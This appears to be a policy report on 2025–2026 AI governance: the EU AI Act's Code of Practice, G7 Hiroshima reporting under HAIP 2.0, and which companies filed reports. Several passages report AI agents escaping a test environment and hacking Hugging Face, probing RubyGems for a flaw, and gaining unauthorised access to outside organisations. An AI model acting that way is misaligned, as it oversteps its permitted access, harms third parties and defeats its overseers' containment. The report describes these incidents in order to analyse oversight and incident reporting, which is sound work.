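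After a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, place it in a wider pattern of AI bodies removing "safety" from their names. The British institute had changed its name in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

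The United States stayed in the network, and the new name describes work that Washington could support without returning to the language of AI safety that Vance had rejected in Paris. Britain's appointment as coordinator is one of the clearest cases of another government taking a leading post in AI governance that the United States once held. But the coordinator has little authority over the network's ten voluntary members, and the network cannot require companies to do anything.

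Its joint tests have been modest. Members tested a shared approach on one of Meta's Llama models before the San Francisco meeting. They then published exercises on testing models in several languages and, in July 2025, on testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The main aim was to learn how to run such tests consistently, so the results can't be used to judge which company's model is safest. Better methods could help companies include test scores in their Hiroshima reports, which few did in the first round, but the institutes have no part in checking those reports under the OECD's rules.

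### What the EU asks of developers, and who signed

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, to document their models and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce serious dangers, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were early examples.

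On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the code, which is separate from the similarly named Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of the most advanced models need the third.

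That chapter covers many of the same topics as the Hiroshima Code but is stricter. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists four risks that these providers must always manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each provider must write a safety framework and, by the time it releases a model, send a report on that model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

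Companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, but the Act binds them either way. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way.

Euronews journalist Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign and that Meta had said it would not. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories. At least eight were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

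| Company | EU Code of Practice, September 2026 | Hiroshima report by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed in full | Yes |
| Salesforce | Not on the list | Yes |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | No |
| Mistral AI (France) | Signed in full | No |
| Meta | Refused to sign | No |

The EU secured safety commitments from xAI and Mistral, neither of which had filed a Hiroshima report. The other leading American signatories were already willing to report to the OECD. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the AI Act when it offers its models in the EU.

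However, signing does not ensure that a company is careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which came last. Two of the three had signed the EU's safety chapter, while Meta, which had refused, rose to fourth place. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and its grades depend on reviewers' judgement, but Mistral's result is awkward for the EU, which wants its law to set the standard for others.

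### The first use of the new powers

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The delay was meant to give companies time to work with the AI Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, have a model taken off the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

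The approach of that date seems to have prompted OpenAI to act. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on 31 July that the company had set out how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the Code. Also in July, the French AI safety organisation CeSIA listed the Commission's coming powers in *Attachez vos ceintures* and questioned whether it would use them.

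Two sets of incidents that summer gave the Commission a reason to try. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

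By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

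A case against either company could fail because the Act exempts research activities and both sets of incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission might also point to the Code of Practice, which both companies signed. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, the Code's incident commitments cover a model's whole life, not only the period after release. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act, so it cannot extend the Act to activities the law exempts.

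### A partial delay and American pressure

The EU postponed some of its AI rules while it was starting to enforce those for advanced models. Organisations that use AI for certain high-risk purposes will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The EU also delayed a requirement to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, although Dastra, a compliance software company, says the other transparency duties in the same article kept their dates. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for incident reports under the EU's AI, cybersecurity and data protection laws, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). This would reduce duplication without removing the duty to report.

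American trade pressure may have contributed to the delay. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies, and he repeated the threat in August. He mainly objected to digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, but the threat was broad enough to cover the AI Act.

European companies wanted a delay too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Mistral's, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. Their lobbying explains the postponement at least as well as American pressure does. The powers that matter most to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are those over advanced models, and the Commission gained them on the planned date. If the EU had been giving way mainly to the United States, it would probably have delayed those first.

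### How EU duties compare with the Hiroshima questionnaire

A company that complies with EU law has already collected much of what it needs for a Hiroshima report. In June 2026, CeSIA compared the revised Hiroshima questionnaire with EU rules and found that 80 percent of the questions concern matters the rules also cover. Of these questions, 58 percent align strongly or partly with the EU's requirements (Ségerie and Salter, *Bridging frameworks*, 2026).

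The second percentage applies only to the questions counted in the first, so about 46 percent of the questionnaire aligns strongly or partially with EU law. That overlap is useful to a company's lawyers, but it is smaller than the 80 percent figure suggests. The comparison also measures only how much of the questionnaire EU law covers. A Hiroshima report would probably satisfy a smaller share of EU duties, because a general description of company policy can answer many Hiroshima questions, while the AI Office expects a report on each advanced model.

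Two schemes cover incident reporting in very different ways. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The law firm says many of these terms are vague or undefined.

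The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for this. A company must track and document relevant information, report a serious incident to the AI Office and take corrective action. It has two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

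The Hiroshima Code also covers incidents, and IAPP's *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process* lists them among the Code's main areas of action. But the questionnaire mainly asks how an organisation handles incidents in general.

| | EU rules for the most advanced models | Hiroshima reporting framework |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A serious incident | The yearly update |
| Deadline | Two to fifteen days for a first report under the Code of Practice | Twelve months after the last report |
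| What the company sends | An account of the incident and its response | An account of its general practice |
| Who reads it | The AI Office | Anyone |
| Who checks it | The AI Office can investigate | OECD staff check that it is complete, not that it is correct |
| Penalty | A fine of up to 3 percent of turnover | Removal from the list |

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows the difference this makes. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. But it filed no incident report on RubyGems, a software registry that its agents had targeted in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September. Independent security researchers revealed the case and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. The company also did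 not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

None of these three incidents would have required a separate report under the Hiroshima framework. OpenAI could have described its incident procedures in its next yearly update and stayed on the list. OpenAI reported one of the three under EU law, which led Euractiv to suggest that the company was interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) argues that companies still largely decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

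Both schemes therefore begin with the company's own judgement, but the AI Office can question a company that stays silent. The law may not always help it do so. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and does little damage is alarming, yet it may cause none of the kinds of harm the Act lists.

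One clear advantage of the Hiroshima framework is that the public can read the reports. The public learned that OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems from a Commission spokesperson, who confirmed it to a journalist. A company that describes its incidents in detail in a Hiroshima report would give customers and researchers information they cannot get from its confidential filings in Brussels.

### Does EU law lead the G7 or divide it?

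The argument that the EU leads through law rests on its market. The EU can set conditions for models sold in Europe without American consent, whereas the United States can block any G7 statement. A company may answer a voluntary questionnaire to please its customers and stop when they lose interest. It has a more lasting reason to keep records for the AI Office, and it can reuse them for the OECD. xAI's signature suggests that EU law influences at least one developer that showed no interest in the Hiroshima Process.

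Critics can reply that the G7 will find it harder to agree when only some members accept the same law. France, Germany and Italy apply the AI Act, while the United States, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom do not. Japan passed a law in 2025 that relies on voluntary compliance, and Vance attacked European regulation in his Paris speech. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic, the United States may treat it as a trade dispute and become less willing to sign joint texts on AI.

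So far the evidence does not show that the EU's law has divided the G7. Members already had different plans in 2023, when they agreed that each could carry out the Hiroshima Code in its own way. *Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, an article published by Cambridge University Press, finds that the code aligns closely with existing policies across the G7. The United States also endorsed favourable wording about the reporting framework in Montreal in December 2025, four months after the EU's duties for advanced models took effect. Its dislike of European regulation evidently did not stop it from accepting the G7's voluntary scheme. An EU fine would test that arrangement more than anything the EU had done by early December 2026.

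The EU seeks international agreement alongside its own law. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, it renewed its push for global AI rules, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Virkkunen said that Brussels was pursuing them through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack often cross borders. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to work with Congress but said that it would take time. Congress can pass laws and approve budgets, but the administration decides what the United States accepts in the G7, and the EU had not persuaded Trump.

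At home, the Commission also needs people who can test what companies tell it. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), from the German think tank interface, warned at the start that the rules would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce them. In November 2026 CeSIA, two other organisations and several researchers pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office can impose fines but needs more technical evidence. Britain's institute has no power to fine, but it has experience of testing advanced models, and because the UK and the EU both belong to the testing network, they could share methods without waiting for the G7 to agree.

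## France's G7 presidency in 2026 and the revised reporting framework

France took over the G7 presidency in January 2026, less than a year after the United States refused to sign the declaration of France's AI summit in Paris. This time the United States agreed to joint texts, one by digital ministers in Paris on 29 May and others by leaders at Evian in mid-June. On 28 May, the OECD launched a revised questionnaire for the Hiroshima Process, known as HAIP 2.0. The United States cooperated more than many Europeans had expected, but little of that cooperation concerned the conduct of the companies that build the most advanced systems.

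### The ministers' declaration

Newman and Coin-Deleau (2026) reported that in February France named four digital priorities for its presidency: AI security, the use of AI by small companies, sustainable technology and the protection of children online. The declaration that the G7 (2026) ministers adopted in Paris has a section on each, but the ministers renamed the third "resilience and resource efficiency".

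AI's energy use was a key point of disagreement with the United States during months of negotiations, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). Ministers accepted that AI will put growing pressure on electricity grids and promised to encourage the voluntary sharing of ways to make models and hardware more efficient. They did not mention climate change or emissions. The English text on the University of Toronto's G7 website has two stray closing brackets in this passage. Negotiators use square brackets to mark disputed wording, so they may have been arguing over the passage until late in the talks.

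According to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, conceded that detailed and forceful commitments were a lot to ask of Washington. She said her aim had been to get Washington to recognise that the subject needed discussing, which it had not done at the start. She also acknowledged that France would have liked to go further, and falling short gave her good reason to describe her aim modestly.

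The ministers addressed AI risk more directly than the leaders had at Kananaskis. They recognised that AI systems may have design flaws and security weaknesses, and that malicious people may use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. But they promised a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks and kept the Canadian formula of "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI. The words "safe" and "safety" appear only in passages about children. The main new step on advanced AI is a promise to start discussing how to make risk assessment methods easier to compare, with the OECD and members of the testing network that Britain coordinates.

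| Subject | What all the members agreed | What France did in its own name |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | To start discussions on comparing risk assessments | – |
| AI-generated content | To keep national experts talking about ways to detect it | A "Meta-detector" that combines several detection tools |
| Open AI models | A non-binding vocabulary for degrees of openness | – |
| Small firms | A tool, built with the OECD, for judging how ready they are to use AI | – |
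| AI agents | – | A policy paper led by Inria, a state research institute |
| Energy and resources | To recognise the pressure on grids and share good practice | Two overviews, one on resource efficiency and one on measuring the energy AI models use |
| Children online | A common set of principles | A plan for discussions on a scientific initiative |

Ministers only "note" the French papers on agents and energy. Governments often use this verb for work they do not want to endorse, and it allowed the United States to let the papers through without accepting their contents. The request for one of the papers, the overview of energy measurement, came from the G7's 2025 work plan, to which the United States had agreed.

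The declaration's passage on the Hiroshima Process is more favourable than the one Canada obtained in Montreal. Ministers commended the revised reporting framework, called it a key platform for bringing different approaches to AI risk closer together, and recognised efforts to attract more participants. They also welcomed the Action Plan that Japan's Friends Group had announced in March. The Trump administration thus endorsed the framework for a second time. But the ministers did not call on developers to file reports, and they offered the OECD no money.

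The ministers also pointed to "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the framework. On 1 May, however, the OECD's website had reports from only 25 organisations, according to a guide by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. That was one more than in November. The ministers were probably referring to the 57 organisations that had pledged to use the new form.

### AI at the Evian summit

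The leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June and assigned AI risk mainly to finance and cybersecurity officials. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" what AI could mean for the financial sector, productivity and jobs. They asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information on frontier models "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. They set no deadlines for this work. The statement does not mention the Hiroshima Process, which appeared five times in the Kananaskis statement and its annex.

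Leaders were more demanding about children. In a separate joint statement, they called on technology companies to develop ways to check users' ages and to make AI chatbots safer for young people, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026).

The summit produced nine joint statements. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) contrasts this with the previous year, when Canada issued a chair's summary after Trump left early, although the 2025 statement on AI was joint. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told reporters that regulating AI had become "imperative", but the leaders' statement on growth contains no commitment to regulate it. France later sought a promise of outside testing through the November Paris Call, which the United States did not sign.

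The discussion had changed just before the summit, when the Trump administration, citing national security, told Anthropic on 12 June to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. Anthropic complied by taking the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for everyone. One fear was that people could use Mythos, which finds flaws in software, to attack the systems it was meant to protect.

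The other G7 members had suddenly lost access to American technology they wanted for their own defences. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reported that leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use the models. The statement on growth does not mention the scheme, so France and the others left Evian without a written promise of access.

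Macron thought it "a good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but called their reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist". Washington still took AI risk seriously enough to cut off its allies, but it acted alone. Its single order to one company changed what every other G7 member could use. None of the governments trying to lead the Hiroshima Process had comparable power over an American developer.

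The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined the leaders for a working lunch on the last day. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, notes that leading AI companies from every G7 country and one from India also took part, and interprets the guest list as a sign of a wish to depend less on the United States. Digital subjects accounted for 47 percent of the leaders' commitments at Kananaskis and a smaller share at Evian, but Bitter argues that the substance of the Evian commitments more than made up for the smaller share. This overrates the statement on growth, in which the leaders mostly ask officials to continue discussions. Bitter also quotes a promise of common standards for assessing AI models without naming the source, which is not the statement on growth.

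### What changed in HAIP 2.0

The OECD launched the new questionnaire on 28 May at an event organised by Tech7, a technology group attached to the G7 (OECD, 2026). On 2 June it presented the questionnaire again at a side event of its annual ministerial meeting, where a panel discussed how common reporting could support national policies and build trust across borders. Ministers did not have to approve anything at the side event, and the main meeting ended with a statement by its chair alone.

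The first questionnaire relied on open questions, and many organisations did not know whether to describe one model or the whole company. Bogen and colleagues found that small firms in particular often could not answer questions about training data or risk controls because their suppliers or clients held the information. Some specialised companies thought the scheme was only for developers of large models. In January 2026 the study recommended mixing structured and open questions and telling each type of organisation which ones to answer.

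The OECD revised the reporting framework after a trial with organisations from seven countries. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, respondents first state whether they develop models, build applications on them, or deploy AI systems in their own work. Symbols beside each question show which of these groups should answer it. Many questions have tick boxes followed by space for a description. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, readers can now see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

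The revised framework keeps the same seven themes but reduces the number of questions from 39 to 31. The form has shortened by less than those figures suggest, because the new questions include more than 40 lettered follow-ups. A small firm will probably save more time by ticking boxes and skipping questions meant for other organizations than it will from the lower question count.

The revised form refers throughout to AI agents, which the original did not mention. Organisations report whether they develop or deploy agents and which controls they apply, such as limits on the tools an agent may use, human approval of sensitive actions, and logs of its actions. They can also report that they have no such controls yet. Other questions cover the risks of several agents interacting and emergency measures such as interrupting an agent or withdrawing its authority.

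The written descriptions still matter, because in the early answers they showed a difference that a count of ticked boxes would have hidden. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 20 of the 26 organisations in the new round that build or use agents reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system around the model, including its tools, its data and the other systems it connects to. Some of the rest may do this without having written about it.

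Some additions came from outside the G7. Two of them, on testing models in more languages and cultures and on publishing statistics about how people use AI, follow commitments associated with India's AI summit in February 2026. The OECD also asks whether any government AI safety or security institute is involved in an organisation's testing. A yes would be one of the few signs in a report that someone outside the company had examined its systems, though the form has no question about what the institute found.

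The OECD also removed some language that the Trump administration dislikes. Two of the original questions referred to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which American diplomats had opposed in UN texts during 2025. The new form refers to "societal or public benefits" instead. It also uses "fairness" and "information integrity" where the old form used "harmful bias" and "disinformation". No public evidence shows that Washington requested these changes, and they may be simple editing. The new form still covers human rights and environmental research, so a deliberate purge is unlikely. But the OECD was apparently still waiting for the United States to pay its fee, which gave it a reason to avoid needless arguments over wording.

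### One question before and after

A question about secure testing shows what the new format gains and loses. The OECD's original form, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, included the question "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" Organisations answered in their own words, so responses could range from several pages about procedures to a statement that the organisation tests securely where appropriate.

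The new version is "What security measures are used in testing AI systems?", with a list of 15 measures that includes cutting the test environment off from outside networks, restricting internet access, and disabling dangerous capabilities during a test. Researchers can now count how many developers claim to restrict internet access and see which do not. Under the old form, they would have had to read every report and guess what it meant when a company didn't mention a measure.

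But the OECD no longer asks when an organisation uses these measures. Respondents tick whatever applies to "any AI technologies" they develop or deploy, so a company that isolates every dangerous test can tick the same box as one that isolates a single product. The only follow-up question is which team is responsible. Respondents may also leave the list blank and describe their approach under "other", where the old problem of answers in general terms can recur.

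If OpenAI had ticked a box for network isolation before its agents broke out during a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, readers would have known that the company claimed to have this protection, but not whether it worked or covered that test. For this kind of risk, a short account of how the company checks its own barriers would be more useful than the whole checklist.

Some questions lost detail, but HAIP 2.0 covers unreasonable risks more fully. The old form asked in a single sentence how an organisation classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The new one adds a separate written question on how the organisation decides that a severe risk has become unreasonable. It invites examples and an explanation of how safeguards increase as a model becomes more capable. A company without formal thresholds can describe how it makes decisions instead. This is one of the most useful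 questions for judging an advanced developer, and checkboxes could not replace it.

### The dispute over widening the scheme

The G7 originally wanted the framework to monitor developers of advanced AI. A small company that buys a chatbot for its customer service has little to report about dangerous capabilities or the security of model weights. If hundreds of such companies file reports, governments can cite a rising total even while the most important developers submit nothing. The ministers praised broader engagement, which suggests that this is a real risk.

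The list of pledges in May partly supports the objection. It includes OpenAI and Mistral AI, but also RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and the South Korean preparatory school that took part in the first round. Many of the others are French, such as Capgemini, Criteo and Safran.AI. France had produced no reports in 2025, so its presidency clearly helped to recruit companies, though most of them do not train the most capable models.

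Canada's government had already identified three of the Code's eleven actions as especially hard for small firms, in a toolkit published after its presidency and described in the Japanese ministry's guide. They include two central parts of the Code, finding and reducing risks before release (the first action) and watching for misuse afterwards. Small firms often depend on their suppliers for this work. HAIP 2.0 has a box for organisations whose contracts leave cybersecurity to the model or infrastructure provider. The box lets these organisations answer honestly, but readers must then look to the large developer for information about cybersecurity.

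The OECD defends the change mainly as a way to spread good practice and the use of AI. Yasushi Masaki, its deputy secretary-general, said that letting more organisations show their practices would "contribute to the adoption of AI". This aim fits the priorities of Washington and of the G7 under Canada and France, but it differs from monitoring developers. GPAI's members had also asked for the change. The OECD says that ministers and heads of delegation at one GPAI meeting named the framework's accessibility, scope and participation among their priorities.

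A better argument for including deployers is that harm often depends on how an organisation uses a model. A hospital or bank may connect a carefully tested model to sensitive records without adequate controls. Reports from deployers could reveal such weaknesses and show what information they are not getting from developers. The wider scope is also not entirely new. Bogen and colleagues point out that the G7's founding documents already allowed deployers to take part, and start-ups and auditors had helped to test the first form in 2024.

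Bogen and colleagues still preferred a separate "HAIP-lite" for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations in the main framework. The OECD instead gave everyone the same form and used the symbols to direct them to different questions. This keeps all the reports in one place, but a short report from a deployer and a detailed one from a model developer get the same listing.

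The study also recommended opening the scheme to companies from 13 ineligible Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, and adding a question about outside audits of the report. The OECD kept its rule on eligible countries and did not add the question. Its changes made the scheme easier to join for firms that already qualified, but did not help outsiders verify their claims.

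The objection is weaker when applied to the questionnaire itself, because advanced developers still face questions about severe risks, model weights and testing, as well as new ones about agents. The greater risk is in how governments measure success, since a one-year presidency has an incentive to celebrate a large number of new participants. Respondents must now declare their role, so anyone can count the model developers separately from the deployers.

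## June to November 2026: did US companies keep reporting?

Five of the six large American companies that filed Hiroshima reports in 2025 (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) filed again in 2026 under the revised questionnaire. The sixth, Amazon, had not done so by 30 November. Meta and xAI did not file in either year.

The OECD does not verify the answers in the reports, so filing one does not show that a company follows the Code of Conduct. The OECD's public list is good evidence of who took part, but it does not show how carefully they test their models.

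### The count by country

The OECD published 31 second-round reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. These 35 include reports from 16 of the 25 organisations in the first round.

| Country | First round | Published 2 October 2026 | Second round by 30 November | First-round organisations that returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Japan | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| France | 0 | 9 | 10 | – |
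| Canada | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 35 | 16 |

Five of seven American organisations returned, compared with six of nine Japanese ones and five of nine from other countries. The Americans therefore dropped out at a slightly lower rate than the Japanese, whose government sponsors the scheme. A higher rate would be expected if American retrenchment had put companies off. The numbers are small, and one more American departure would have reversed that order, but there is no sign of an American retreat.

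No British or Italian organisation appears in either round. Britain's government tests advanced models and coordinates the international testing network, so the absence of British companies from the G7's reporting scheme is a little odd. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but the OECD lists Google as American.

### The American companies one by one

| Organisation | First-round report | Pages | Named among the pledges in May 2026 | Second-round report by 30 November |
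|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 April 2025 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Google | 18 April 2025 | 28 | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Microsoft | 15 April 2025 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Salesforce | 15 April 2025 | 34 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 31 October 2025 | 23 | Yes | No |
| West Lake | 17 March 2025 | 13 | No | No |
| Felaris Global | None | – | No | Yes |
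| SUHUL | None | – | No | Yes |
| Meta | None | – | No | No |
| xAI | None | – | No | No |

Google's place in the table is inferred, because the OECD's list, as it stood on 30 November, had one American entry in each round with no company name. The 2025 entry must be Google's, because Google is the only American company among the first 24 filers, as listed by Bogen and colleagues, that would otherwise be missing from the OECD's list. The 2026 entry is very probably Google's too. The OECD (2026) named the organisations that had pledged to use the new form in alphabetical order, with a gap between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would be.

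Amazon's absence is harder to interpret. It pledged in May 2026, but its first report had come out only on 31 October 2025, six months after those of the other large American companies. At the end of November 2026, it was a month past the anniversary of that report. That delay is too short to call a withdrawal, especially since the other five companies all let more than thirteen months pass between their two reports. They could hardly have reported sooner, because the OECD did not launch the new form until 28 May. The OECD was then asking for reports by 1 September if they were to count in its next full analysis, but by November it had moved the date to 15 January 2027. If Amazon has still filed nothing by then, its absence will be stronger evidence of withdrawal.

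The American total is seven in both rounds, but two of the companies changed. Felaris Global and SUHUL, both little-known firms, replaced Amazon, which has one of the world's largest cloud businesses, and West Lake, a tiny education and research business.

A company that stops reporting faces few consequences. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports every year, but SoftBank's report of April 2025 was still on the list nineteen months later, as were those of the other eight organisations that had not reported again. The old reports appear in the same table as the new ones, perhaps as an archive, so a visitor has to check the dates to see who has stopped.

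### Newcomers and unkept pledges

Fifteen of the 31 organisations in the October batch had never filed before. Nine were French, three Canadian, one Japanese and one American. The fifteenth was Criteo, a French advertising company whose listing gives Luxembourg as its country.

Seven of the nine French newcomers had pledged in May, around the time of the G7 ministers' meeting in Paris, so France's presidency probably brought them in. They include the Paris metro operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt and the legal research company Jus Mundi. The most useful addition for anyone interested in advanced AI is the Canadian developer Cohere, the only one of the fifteen known chiefly for training large language models.

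The pledges were a poor guide to which organisations would report. The OECD named 55 organisations in May, not counting a gap in the list that was probably Google. By the end of November, 20 of the 55 had filed. The other 35 include Mistral AI, Capgemini, Zalando and two of Japan's better-known AI companies, SoftBank and Preferred Networks. Fourteen organisations that were not on the May list also filed, including Anthropic. Six months after G7 ministers had praised the broader engagement, the second round had ten more reports than the first, a far smaller increase than the pledges had promised.

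Mistral, the G7's most prominent European developer, has so far filed nothing for the OECD to publish, though it may still file before the January date. Its case stands out because it helped shape the original questionnaire and, after not filing in 2025, promised to file in 2026, under a French presidency that was recruiting French companies.

### What a second report has to add

A company that files every year could repeat its first report in its second. Whether the second adds anything new depends partly on how much the first one covered, and Anthropic and OpenAI covered very different amounts in 2025.

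Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers all 39 questions in ten pages. In 33 answers, Anthropic did little more than refer readers to its website, usually to a named section of its Transparency Hub. The exceptions include a bare "yes", a short account of staff training and a paragraph on how users learn they are talking to an AI system. Asked when it updates its risk policies, Anthropic described its legal status as a public benefit corporation and added another link.

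Anthropic has since rewritten the material behind those links. Most of them lead to its *Voluntary Commitments*, which now describes a framework for complying with SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. California passed the law in September 2025, five months after Anthropic filed. The safety policy at the centre of the 2025 report, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has also changed. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse what it called a "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0. Anthropic may keep the older versions elsewhere, but the OECD's record does not contain them. Anyone who opens the 2025 report now to check what Anthropic was promising that April will find later promises instead.

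Bogen and colleagues had warned that this could happen with reports built out of links. It took about a year.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is three times as long and mostly in the company's own words. OpenAI wrote that a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release, and that one with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. It said it gave more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, access to GPT-4o before launch. It also named the outside groups that had tested its models, including the British and American government institutes. A journalist or a former employee could check such statements against what the company did.

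Even this fuller report had gaps that mattered later. On secure testing, OpenAI mentioned restricted access, audit logs and monitoring, but not cutting test environments off from the internet. That protection was at issue in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The old question did not require OpenAI to mention it, but the new form has boxes for it, so this is the first thing to compare in OpenAI's two reports.

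The redesign replaced many open questions with lists, so a shorter report may now hold more facts, and page counts will not measure progress between the two years. A better test is whether a developer's compulsory written answers are specific. One of these answers must explain who has the authority to release a model, what evidence they need and who must sign off. The Future of Life Institute found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked clear decision authority, numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. A plain answer from any of the three companies that file would therefore provide useful information that another link to its framework would not.

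### The OECD's first findings on agents

So far the OECD has presented the new answers mainly as totals. Its November article on risk management describes the reports as evidence of how organisations turn their commitments into practice, though the reports are the organisations' own accounts of what they do.

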